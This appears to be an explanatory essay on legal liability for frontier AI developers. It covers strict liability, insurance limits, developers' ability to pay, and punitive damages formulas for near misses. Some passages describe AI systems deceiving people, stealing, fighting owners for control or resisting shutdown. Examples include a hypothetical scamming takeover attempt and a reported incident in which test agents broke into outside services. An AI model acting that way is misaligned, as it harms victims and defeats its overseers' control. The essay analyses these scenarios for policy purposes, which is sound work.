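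Many economists would say that commonness should not matter. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell (2018) found that only the United States limits strict liability by requiring that an activity be uncommon. He argued that courts define common usage so broadly that very few activities are clearly uncommon. He calls the requirement a serious policy mistake because it exempts dangerous activities for being popular, and he would keep only the condition about danger. If he is right, AI's being in common use has little bearing on whether strict liability for it is a good idea, though common use would still be a good defence in most American courts.

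### Tigers and guns

Even if frontier AI is uncommon, a developer usually sells its model, and courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers or distributors of dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun maker, Oregon's highest court required the danger to be inherent in the activity. Selling a gun does not hurt anyone until somebody misuses it. A developer whose customer commits a crime with its model would make the same argument.

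Weil thinks AI differs from guns because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas developers can and do build safeguards that block some uses of a model and allow others. He attributes the gun industry's protection mainly to politics, particularly a 2005 act of Congress that shields makers and dealers from suits over crimes committed with their products. However, the Oregon decision came twenty years before that act, so judges had their own reasons for sparing sellers. A plaintiff suing over harm from AI would have to overcome those reasons.

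A criminal's act does not automatically break the chain of causation. In negligence, a defendant can be liable for a crime when the risk of that crime was what made its conduct careless, as when a lab fails to secure anthrax against theft. The rule in strict liability is less settled. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, the operator remains liable when a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless act contributes to the harm, but the provision does not mention deliberate wrongdoing. A plaintiff could argue that a model able to help make a bioweapon is dangerous because criminals will want it, though a defendant would likely cite the gun cases in reply.

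The doctrine suits misalignment better than misuse. When an AI system does something harmful that nobody asked it to do, the danger seems inherent in the system, and the developer looks more like the owner of a tiger. This is especially so when the model runs on the developer's own computers. Under strict liability, the patients in Weil's clinical trial example would not have to identify the test that the developer should have run, but they would have to persuade a judge that training or releasing the system was abnormally dangerous. That might not be much easier if the system was an ordinary commercial one.

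No court seems to have applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to software. In his law review paper, Weil himself calls doing so a significant extension of the existing doctrine, though one consistent with the reasons for it.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could say which abilities should trigger strict liability. He sees no natural boundary between a model that can carry out a long cyberattack on its own, one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that finds them only in simple code. They differ only in risk, and he thinks a negligence court would weigh those differences more openly. This is a fair criticism of a rule developed by judges case by case, but a legislature can publish a somewhat arbitrary line in advance. California did this when it defined "catastrophic risk" in its 2025 law on frontier AI. The definition covers a model that, without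 meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human did it.

### When the developer captures only part of the benefit

Weil's fourth premise is that strict liability inhibits a developer only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. Customers' benefits can reach the developer through higher prices, but some benefits go to people who never pay. Suppose a model that finds security flaws is worth $10 billion to society, partly because it makes the internet safer for everyone, while its developer earns $2 billion and its expected harm is $3 billion. Releasing it would make society $7 billion better off, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

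This is Ramakrishnan's main objection, and he thinks it is especially serious for general-purpose models, whose benefits spread widely. Defenders of strict liability have long answered, as an English judge did in 1880, that if a dangerous machine cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that this is true only if the machine's earnings reflect its full value. He suspects that lawsuits have driven some vaccines off the market, and cites research that credits later liability protection with reviving the vaccine industry.

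Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize developers for the benefits they don't capture. In the example, a subsidy of more than $1 billion would be enough to get the model released. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could estimate the right amount for a technology with so many uses, and says that a general subsidy would leave many smaller decisions distorted.

One of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose the average answer is worth $15 to the person who asks, and one answer in a million contributes to an overdose costing $10 million. The expected harm is then $10 per answer, so the model should answer. But if the developer earns a few cents per answer and must pay for every overdose, it will make the model refuse, even if it receives a large annual grant. Only a payment for each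 useful answer would change that, and nobody is likely to set one up. Under negligence, the developer would pay only when it was unreasonable to answer.

The objection is much weaker against Weil's actual proposal, because medical advice is not an abnormally dangerous activity and negligence would still govern it. The objection still applies to abilities that are both dangerous and useful. Ramakrishnan imagines a future in which powerful hacking tools are so widespread that publishing another helps defenders more than attackers. Under strict liability, the developer of that tool would have to pay for the attacks without any credit for helping defenders.

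If a system might escape human control, it is harder to imagine large benefits that depend on releasing it immediately, and excessive caution may only delay its release by some months. Excessive caution about cyber tools does real harm, however, and Weil's appeal to subsidies does not remove that harm.

Other critics worry about differences between state rules. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, arguing that fragmented state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answered that a moratorium threatened to remove emerging ways of holding developers to account and put nothing in their place. He concedes that strong liability in one country might push developers abroad. They could still be sued wherever their systems hurt people,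 but a victim may not be able to collect from a company with few assets in her country.

### A jailbroken model and a scam

Weil describes a hard case in which a developer does all the standard safety training and testing before releasing a model. Someone then jailbreaks the model, bypassing its safeguards, and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable today, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

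Strict liability would not obviously change that. The test in section 20 concerns physical harm, and the scam's victims lost money. A court could also hold that fraud is not the danger that makes frontier AI abnormal, and that the seller of a useful tool is not liable for a customer's crimes. The scammer is plainly liable but may be hard to find. If another company had built the service he used and ignored obvious signs of fraud, the victims might sue it for negligence, though courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. A legislature could close these gaps, but section 20 as written does not, so the scam is a rather weak argument for strict liability.

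If the user had instead used the jailbroken model to attack a hospital's computers and patients had died, the injury would be physical. The case for calling the model's release abnormally dangerous would then be much stronger if the model could plan and carry out most of the attack itself. Under strict liability, the patients' families would not need to show which extra safeguard would have worked, but they would still need to distinguish the gun cases.

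Developers should not be liable for every crime their models make easier. Ramakrishnan describes a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into databases, and another that lets someone spread malware by sending email faster. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing either one. Weil's narrower rule would not cover either release, since teaching and sending email are not abnormally dangerous.

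### Public weights and a stranger's changes

The chain of responsibility gets longer when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and the developer can no longer monitor it or correct new flaws. Suppose a stranger removes the safeguards and retrains the model to run chemical equipment. A factory installs his version, which releases a toxic gas and does $30 million of harm to neighbors.

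Under Weil's proposal, a judge would decide whether each step was abnormally dangerous. If publishing the original weights was abnormally dangerous, the developer would be strictly liable. If only the alteration was, the stranger would be strictly liable, and the neighbours would have to prove negligence to recover from the developer or the factory. Negligence would probably be easiest to prove against the factory, because it let an untested system handle toxic gas. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable for harm done with a somewhat modified version of its model. Trout would make the developer alone liable for certain harms.

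Suppose a court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the stranger, 30% to the factory and 20% to the developer. In most American states, which apply joint and several liability, the neighbours could collect the whole $30 million from the developer, which could then seek $9 million from the factory and $15 million from the stranger. If the stranger had vanished or had no money, the developer might have to bear much of his share. In the other states, that $15 million loss would fall on the neighbours. Courts normally divide responsibility according to fault, and Weil admits that this method fits awkwardly when some defendants are liable without fault.

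Hyperdimensional observes that software companies usually disclaim liability in their terms of use. Those terms might limit what the factory could recover from the developer for its own losses, but the neighbours never agreed to them.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability reaches too far up the supply chain. He imagines a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. Holding the developer liable when it had no reason to distrust the university might discourage it from sharing models for good purposes. Courts have been similarly reluctant to make the manufacturers of sound components pay for defects in other companies' finished products, partly because nobody can easily insure against every use of a part. At the other extreme, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach only to particular applications and not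 to the underlying models, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep logs showing who used it for an attack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the attacker used. A company facing strict liability could therefore reduce its expected damages by choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence creates the same incentive, but a jury can treat the choice to publish as evidence of carelessness. Unless there is some way to identify the model used in an attack, strict liability will reward developers for making harm hard to trace.

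### Bills for harm to third parties

Courts could adopt Weil's rule, but only when a suitable case reaches them, which might be too late to influence the relevant companies. A legislature could enact the rule before anyone was hurt. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for AI developers when their systems injured people who had not used them. The bill does not appear to have become law, since Ramakrishnan still described negligence in 2026 as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

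Other states have focused on users of companion chatbots. California has given some users a right to sue, and bills in Michigan and Florida would do the same for minors, with punitive damages in Michigan and up to $10,000 per violation in Florida. None of these measures would help the factory's neighbours. California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In its findings, the legislature hoped that developers would take "due care", which is a negligence standard.

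## Harms too large for any company to pay

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm no matter how careful it had been, but no court can collect more than the developer has. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Because such a company can lose no more than its assets, it has too little reason to prevent the largest harms.

### A precaution the company skips

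Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer has $100 billion in assets that a court could reach. Its next model has a 0.1% chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.05%. The precaution is worth its cost to society because it reduces expected harm by 0.05% of $10 trillion, or $5 billion. But the developer can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by 0.05% of that, or $50 million. The developer therefore skips the precaution. It would break even only if it had $2 trillion to lose.

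A precaution that made the disaster smaller but no less likely would be worth nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. Yet reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save society $9 billion in expectation.

The economist Randolph Beard noticed a small effect in the other direction. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions cost it a little less than they appear to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees with Shavell that this matters little when accidents are unlikely. In the example, the developer would have a 0.05% chance of bankruptcy after taking the $1 billion precaution, so the discount is worth about $500,000. Trout also reports that studies of environmental damage found strong evidence that companies took less care because they could not pay.

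### Three kinds of uninsurable risk

Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm could be so large that nobody could enforce a compensation award. He told Filan that this covers awards that would bankrupt the company, disasters after which the legal system no longer works, and human extinction.

When a company goes bankrupt, the courts still work and the victims share whatever it has. More assets or more insurance would therefore mean more compensation, and a company with more assets would also have more to lose. Neither assets nor insurance would help after human extinction or a collapse of the courts, because nobody could sue.

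Weil claims that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes for which compensation is not feasible. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, which is more than most companies could cause through ordinary accidents. Someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction would reject that estimate, but might still worry about smaller disasters that would bankrupt any developer.

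The threshold for uninsurable harm depends on how much coverage companies can buy. Weil told Filan that existing policies cover at most about $10 billion, while his paper uses a threshold of $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, those figures correspond to 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. He would start with a low threshold and let companies raise it by showing that they can buy more insurance. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would address the risk of larger harms.

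### How much cover insurers sell

Trout estimates that the largest policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. A company with several policies might have up to $20 billion of coverage, which he takes to be the limit of commercial insurance.

AI developers have far less cover than that. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times. A year later, the reinsurer Munich Re was offering a policy covering AI errors up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

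Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing unmet demand. But Anthropic gave investors a similar description of the market before its initial public offering (IPO). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies also have a reason to be pessimistic in such filings, because investors can sue them for failing to disclose risks.

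American property and casualty insurers hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to owe, according to Trout. That money has to back their policies on every house, car and factory they insure, and all of it would cover only about a ninth of a $10 trillion harm.

Many AI losses could also happen together. Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from policyholders without losses can then cover the claims of the rest. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Many insurers are excluding the risk from their ordinary policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according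 to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

### Could the largest developers pay?

Without insurance, victims depend on the developer's own money. Trout asked whether each developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, the most that insurers might cover. He had no doubt that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic would survive, because their assets were mostly algorithms, brands and employees who could leave. Trout concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness (developers' inability to pay damages) was not the industry's main problem, although he and Weil had both argued earlier that it was.

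His figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic has become much richer since. At the end of June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. Apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. In November the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports, and raised another $26 billion privately, for a total of about $105 billion before fees. Unless it has spent heavily since June, Anthropic could pay $20 billion and have around $200 billion left.

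OpenAI's position is harder to judge because the company has not gone public. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which showed an operating loss of about $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion. In October 2025 the company had roughly $60 billion from investors, and a $20 billion award would have used up a third of it.

However, $20 billion is the value of only 2,000 deaths. Trout's figure makes sense for his purpose of finding out what compulsory insurance could add, but it is much too small to test whether developers have enough at stake to prevent the disasters that worry Weil. A $10 trillion harm would be more than forty times what Anthropic had after its IPO and would bankrupt Google too.

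### Why a high valuation is not money for victims

Anthropic's high market value does not mean it has the cash to pay for such harms. On 19 November, its first day of trading, its value moved by hundreds of billions of dollars while its bank balance stayed the same. The IPO price implied a value of about $1.4 trillion. The shares reached $111.50 that day, which implied about $2 trillion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). They closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

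A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares, and the IPO put only about 5.8% of Anthropic's shares on sale. The rest belong to people and companies whom victims usually can't sue. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both could afford large awards, but shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Anthropic could sell new shares to pay victims, but only at whatever price investors would offer after the disaster. Trout could not tell whether OpenAI's backers would respond to a huge liability by investing more or by trying to get out.

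Victims may also have to share a company's money with its other creditors. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. It can cancel some of these contracts, including a deal with SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). It has to pay for others whether or not it uses the computers.

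In an American bankruptcy, injured people usually rank alongside ordinary suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral. Suppose a developer fails with $200 billion left, owing $300 billion to victims and $500 billion to suppliers. Both groups would get 25 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $75 billion. If the developer had owed money only to the victims, it could have paid two-thirds of their losses.

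### Survival and reputation

A developer's owners can still lose far more than a court can take. If the company fails, they lose all its future profits, which account for most of a high valuation. Victims can't collect that value, but the prospect of losing it may deter the company. If the developer in the first example were worth $2 trillion, the precaution would save its owners 0.05% of that, or $1 billion, just covering its cost. At Anthropic's IPO price it would save them $700 million, not quite enough to cover the cost. Founders may care more than this arithmetic implies, because so much of their wealth is in one company. Business Today reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders would keep shares worth more than $18 billion.

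This is a good reply for harms that are smaller than the company's value and that the public can trace to it. It works best when the victims are customers, because a chatbot that regularly injured its users would lose them. Trout thinks the market already does much to prevent accidents of this kind. Customers care less about injuries to strangers, but a $200 billion cyberattack would probably cost a large developer's owners more through lost business and new regulation than through damages. The reply even has some force for a disaster that stopped the courts from enforcing liability, because the company's shares would probably be worthless too.

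Once the possible harm exceeds the company's value, the deterrent stops growing. If the possible harm in the example were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $50 billion to society, but still only $1 billion to the owners of a $2 trillion company. The owners' fear of dying in an extinction adds to the deterrent, but it is also far too small to reflect the full harm.

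### Races, rescues and optimism

Trying to survive can also make a company less careful. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modelled companies that could fail because of either an accident or poor profits. In their model, a company may take more care than is efficient when accidents are the main threat, but it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict when the main threat is poor profits.

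Trout thinks many AI startups fear falling behind competitors more than they fear a lawsuit. Suppose the $1 billion precaution lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by only 0.05 percentage points, but also delays a model, which raises the chance that competitors will put the company out of business from 5% to 5.2%. A company that cared only about its own survival would skip the precaution.

Competition pushes developers to fix faults that customers notice, such as chatbots making things up, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings no similar advantage. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests neglect, but it doesn't establish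 how much care would be worth its cost.

When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's filing to investors to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Sam Altman, however, says OpenAI delayed its own IPO to address safety concerns, which suggests that competition does not always override safety.

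Reputation is a weaker deterrent when a whole industry shares it. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused a public and regulatory backlash that slowed the growth of the entire American nuclear industry. If one AI developer caused a comparable accident, much of the damage to reputation would fall on its competitors, and the developer would have no reason to take that part into account.

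A developer may also expect the government to rescue it. Trout thinks this is increasingly plausible as administrations of both parties come to see AI as critical to the economy and national security, and some industry officials have already asked for a government backstop. Short of a bailout, the government could provide emergency services, cheap loans or public contracts. But Trout found little help of this kind for the companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and a disaster that turned the public against AI would make a rescue less likely.

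Finally, a company's leaders may misjudge the risk. Trout describes startup founders as unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and says the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Making the company richer would not correct that mistake. Suppose the founder in the example believes the risk is a tenth of its true size. Even if his company had $10 trillion to lose, he would expect the precaution to save it only $500 million, and would still refuse to spend the $1 billion.

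## Punitive damages for near misses: the two formulas

A court cannot make a company pay for human extinction, or collect $10 trillion from a company that has $200 billion. Hanson and Weil would collect damages earlier, after accidents that a company can afford. When an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused vast harm, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the risk it had imposed on everyone else. Hanson and Weil have each written a formula for the amount.

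### Harms that escape suit

Economists mainly justify punitive damages as a way to make up for victims who never sue, and in the late 1990s Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell turned this into a rule. If only a fraction p of the harm leads to a judgment, the damages in each successful case should equal the harm divided by p. Weil gave Filan the example of a harm so small, relative to the cost of proving it, that only one victim in 10,000 sues. If each victim lost $500, the one who sues should collect $5 million, the total harm the company did. On this reasoning, the award does not depend on how badly the company behaved, so even slight carelessness would justify it.

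Weil treats a catastrophe as another harm that escapes suit. The usual multiplier does not work here because p, the probability of liability, is zero, so no award is large enough. He therefore adds the expected cost of the catastrophe (its probability times its size) to the damages in cases that do reach court.

In Polinsky and Shavell's cases, the other 9,999 victims exist, but in Weil's, only the plaintiffs were hurt and the company pays for a disaster that did not happen. This difference doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to release a system, since it cares only about what it can expect to pay, but it matters a lot to anyone who thinks damages should respond to a wrong done to somebody. Weil points out that criminal law punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injury. But an attempted murderer meant to kill, whereas the developer in a near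 miss probably thought its system was safe.

### Hanson's checklist

The formula in Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias is:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total damages owed and H is the harm the victims suffered. M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above zero and F above 1. N is a count of how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent, choosing its own actions in pursuit of a goal
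- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property that did not belong to its owner

Hanson took these conditions from his description of how a foom disaster would unfold, so a case that meets more of them came closer to such a disaster.

Weil described to Filan a failed takeover in which a system scams people on the internet to build up resources before somebody shuts it down. Suppose the victims lost $200 million. The system acted as an agent, had a wide range of abilities, deceived people and stole from them, and its owner monitored it negligently by ignoring signs of trouble, so N is 5. If M is $1 million and F is 3, the damages are $201 million times 243, or about $48.8 billion. If the jury also finds that the system fought its owners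 for control, N is 6 and the damages are about $146.5 billion. If none of the conditions applied, the owner would owe $201 million.

M matters when a close miss does little damage. If the same system had been caught after stealing $1,000, its owner would still owe about $243 million, compared with $243,000 without M.

Weil says Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that it would. Several conditions are matters of degree (a system may be partly self-improving, for example), and he sees no good reason to count all eight equally.

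The breaches that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 show how hard it can be to count Hanson's conditions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, writes that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards, that the model broke into at least four outside services, and that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The data known to have been taken were fairly harmless benchmark answers. Three of the conditions seem to apply: the model was an agent, it took other people's property, and its owner monitored it poorly. Lawyers could argue at length about whether its wide range of abilities contributed to the breaches, whether it deceived anyone, and whether breaking out of a test counts as fighting for control. If the breaches did $10 million of compensable harm, damages would be $297 million with three conditions met and $8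 billion with six. One of the conditions also requires the plaintiff to prove negligence, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

A second weakness is that D rises with H, which may depend mostly on luck. In the scam example, a system caught after taking $2 million would cost its owner $729 million, and the same system caught after taking $200 million would cost $48.8 billion, even though the chance that it would go on to kill everyone might have been the same in both cases.

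Filan suggested a compromise in which experts spend a year designing a checklist that approximates Weil's formula but leaves juries less to decide. Weil liked the idea but didn't think anyone yet knew enough to design a good checklist. Judges probably wouldn't require juries to follow one, but a legislature could write it into a statute.

### Weil's formula

Weil sets out his own formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages owed to one plaintiff are:

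S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the monetary value of the total expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes that the defendant's conduct created. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm to all victims, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harms. An elasticity measures how much precautions that reduce a compensable harm also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

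In the interview, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, so N is $81 billion.

Now suppose the system is the one in Weil's clinical trial and that it injured 100 patients, causing each $2 million of harm. CT is $200 million and each patient's share is 1%. If all the injuries are equally connected to the risk of catastrophe, EP/EA is 1 and each patient gets $810 million in punitive damages, 405 times that patient's compensation.

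The elasticities affect each patient's award when the injuries differ. Suppose 50 patients were hurt because the system manipulated them into taking part, with an elasticity of 0.8, and the other 50 because it miscalculated doses, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Each manipulated patient would get $1.296 billion and each patient given a wrong dose would get $324 million. The total is still $81 billion, as long as the court weights the average by the size of the injuries.

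That arrangement makes sense because a developer that expects to pay more for manipulation will work harder to prevent it, and the same work should make a catastrophe less likely. In a comment on his LessWrong summary, Weil says the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity because he worries that companies would otherwise learn to prevent warning shots without making their systems much safer. However, the ratio EP/EA only moves punitive damages from one kind of case to another. If every compensable harm had an elasticity of 0.01, the ratio would still average 1 and the developer would still owe N. Charging N may be the right way to deter the developer, since N is the cost it imposed on the world, but courts would then award $81 billion in cases with almost no connection to a catastrophe.

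### Expected harm or harm actually done?

Weil's post defines CT in two ways. When he introduces the formula, CT is the total *expected* compensable harm. A few paragraphs later, he says CT should not be hard to estimate because it is just the compensable harm the system "has actually done". The two definitions give the same amount only if the harm was certain to happen.

In the example of the 100 patients, assume that when the developer released the system, there was a 10% chance of this $200 million harm and a 90% chance of no compensable harm. The expected harm was then $20 million. If CT is expected harm, each patient's $2 million is a tenth of CT, so each collects a tenth of N in punitive damages and the 100 patients together collect ten times N. Because the harm had a 10% chance of occurring, the developer pays N on average. If CT is the harm actually done, the patients together collect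 N, and the developer pays a tenth of N on average.

| | CT as expected harm | CT as harm actually done |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $20 million | $200 million |
| Punitive damages if the harm happens | $810 billion | $81 billion |
| Average punitive damages | $81 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Average if the developer halves the chance of the harm but not N | $81 billion | $4.05 billion |

Weil says he wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Only the first column achieves this, so by CT he must mean expected harm. He also says that a measure that reduces compensable harm without reducing N would not lower expected punitive damages unless it eliminated compensable harm altogether. The last row shows that this is false if CT is the harm actually done, because a developer could then halve what it expects to pay by halving the chance of a near miss, even if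 extinction remained just as likely. Dividing by expected harm is the same correction that Polinsky and Shavell make when they divide by p.

Defining CT as expected harm also gives more sensible awards in trivial cases. If the only harm a system ever did was a $1,000 billing error, then under the other definition the plaintiff's share would be 100% and the elasticity of her injury would equal the average, so she would collect $81 billion. If CT is the expected $20 million, and her injury has an elasticity of 0.01 against an expected average of 0.5, she would collect $81,000.

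The drawback is the size of the award when harm does happen. No AI developer could pay $810 billion. A company with $200 billion would go bankrupt one time in ten and pay $20 billion on average, about a quarter of N. Weil's formula was a way around the judgment-proof problem, but the problem returns when near misses are rare. Even if a near miss were certain, a company with $200 billion could pay the full amount only for extinction risks up to about 1 in 400,000. Weil accepts something like this for the worst gambles. He told Filan that the award would be too big to collect if a system had had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

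The harm actually done can also be hard to estimate, because patients would sue at different times, perhaps in different states. If the first jury estimated the harm at $50 million and the total turned out to be $200 million, the first plaintiff would receive $3.24 billion instead of $810 million.

### Putting a number on N

Juries already estimate a plaintiff's compensation for harms such as pain and suffering. Estimating N is much harder, and Weil's post asks AI safety researchers to help. Model evaluations could estimate N for one route to disaster at a time. Some would estimate the probability that the system was capable of causing a particular catastrophe, and others would estimate the probability that it would do so if it could.

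Suppose experts see a 2% chance that a model can guide someone through building a weapon that kills a million people, and a 0.5% chance that this happens if the model is able. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, which adds $1 billion to N. If they also see a 0.1% chance that the model can seize control from humans, and a 0.1% chance that it does so if able, the result is 1 in 1 million, which adds $80 billion. Weil would treat the sum over all routes to catastrophe as a minimum, because testers will not have thought of every route. He suggests that juries also consider a system's general tendencies, such as seeking power, deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

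Tests can't measure probabilities this small with any confidence. Testers who saw no failures in 3,000 trials could say only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, and even that assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Almost all of N in this example comes from the extinction figure. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10 million, N would be $9 billion and each patient would get $90 million. If it were 1 in 100,000, N would be $801 billion and each would get about $8 billion. Experts on AI risk disagree about the chance of extinction by far more than this factor of 100.

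Some of the best-known risk estimates are for AI as a whole. For example, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from Common Dreams, cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that "things go really, really badly". As Weil says, a jury would instead have to decide what risk the company should have seen in one particular system when it trained or released it.

The date matters because the trial takes place after the accident. By then the system has shown that it was misaligned, which makes it look more dangerous, but its owners have probably withdrawn it, so it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In his post, Weil says that evaluators may use the accident to choose which routes to disaster to examine, but should not change their probabilities because of it. Speaking to Filan, he was slightly less strict. He said the way a system failed can reveal what its developer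 knew or should have known, so jurors may update on it, but not too much. Jurors who have just heard from the injured patients might find that limit hard to follow.

A developer can also influence the evidence. Weil defines N by what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the defendant had, or reasonably should have had. A worrying test result therefore increases future damages, which gives developers more reason not to investigate their own systems, the problem that concerns Ramakrishnan. The words "should have had" help somewhat, because a jury could hold a developer responsible for not running a test it should have run. But the plaintiff would then have to name that test, as she would in a negligence case.

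*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) objects that courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely, and fail to use much of the available information. Trout also thinks the signal to developers would be so noisy that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The arithmetic supports him. If N is $81 billion and a near miss is certain, an expert witness who persuades juries to lower their estimate by a tenth saves the developer $8.1 billion.

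Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other complicated trials, and relies on juries' errors to average out. That works only if the company can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose a developer with $200 billion ought to pay $160 billion, and half of juries would award $20 billion and the other half $300 billion. The average award is right, but the developer would pay either $20 billion or its whole $200 billion, for an average of $110 billion. If judges also cut the largest awards below $200 billion, the average payment falls further.

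Jurors might also award more against a company simply because it is rich. As Filan noticed, Polinsky and Shavell argue against this, because wealth has nothing to do with how often harm goes without a lawsuit.

Other policies also need estimates of risk, however, including safety rules and the fee that Trout would charge for each training run.

### Malice or recklessness

American courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and a jury can consider awarding them only if the judge finds enough evidence of either. Weil explains recklessness as something like extreme negligence, conduct that even an ordinarily unreasonable person would have avoided. The developers he worries about have usually done what the rest of the industry does. Patients who would struggle to prove that such a developer was careless would find it even harder to prove that it was reckless.

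According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases when a company did not warn people of a known danger, or knew of an increased risk and did not carry out adequate safety studies. A developer that saw its model manipulate testers and released it without further work might be liable for punitive damages on these grounds.

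Developers' public warnings could also be used as evidence against them. In the draft prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and of models that might not let people shut them down, according to Common Dreams, citing Reuters. A plaintiff's lawyer would read that to a jury. The warning would show that the company knew of the general danger, but not that it ignored a danger in the system that hurt the plaintiff. If courts treated such warnings as admissions of recklessness, companies would stop making them.

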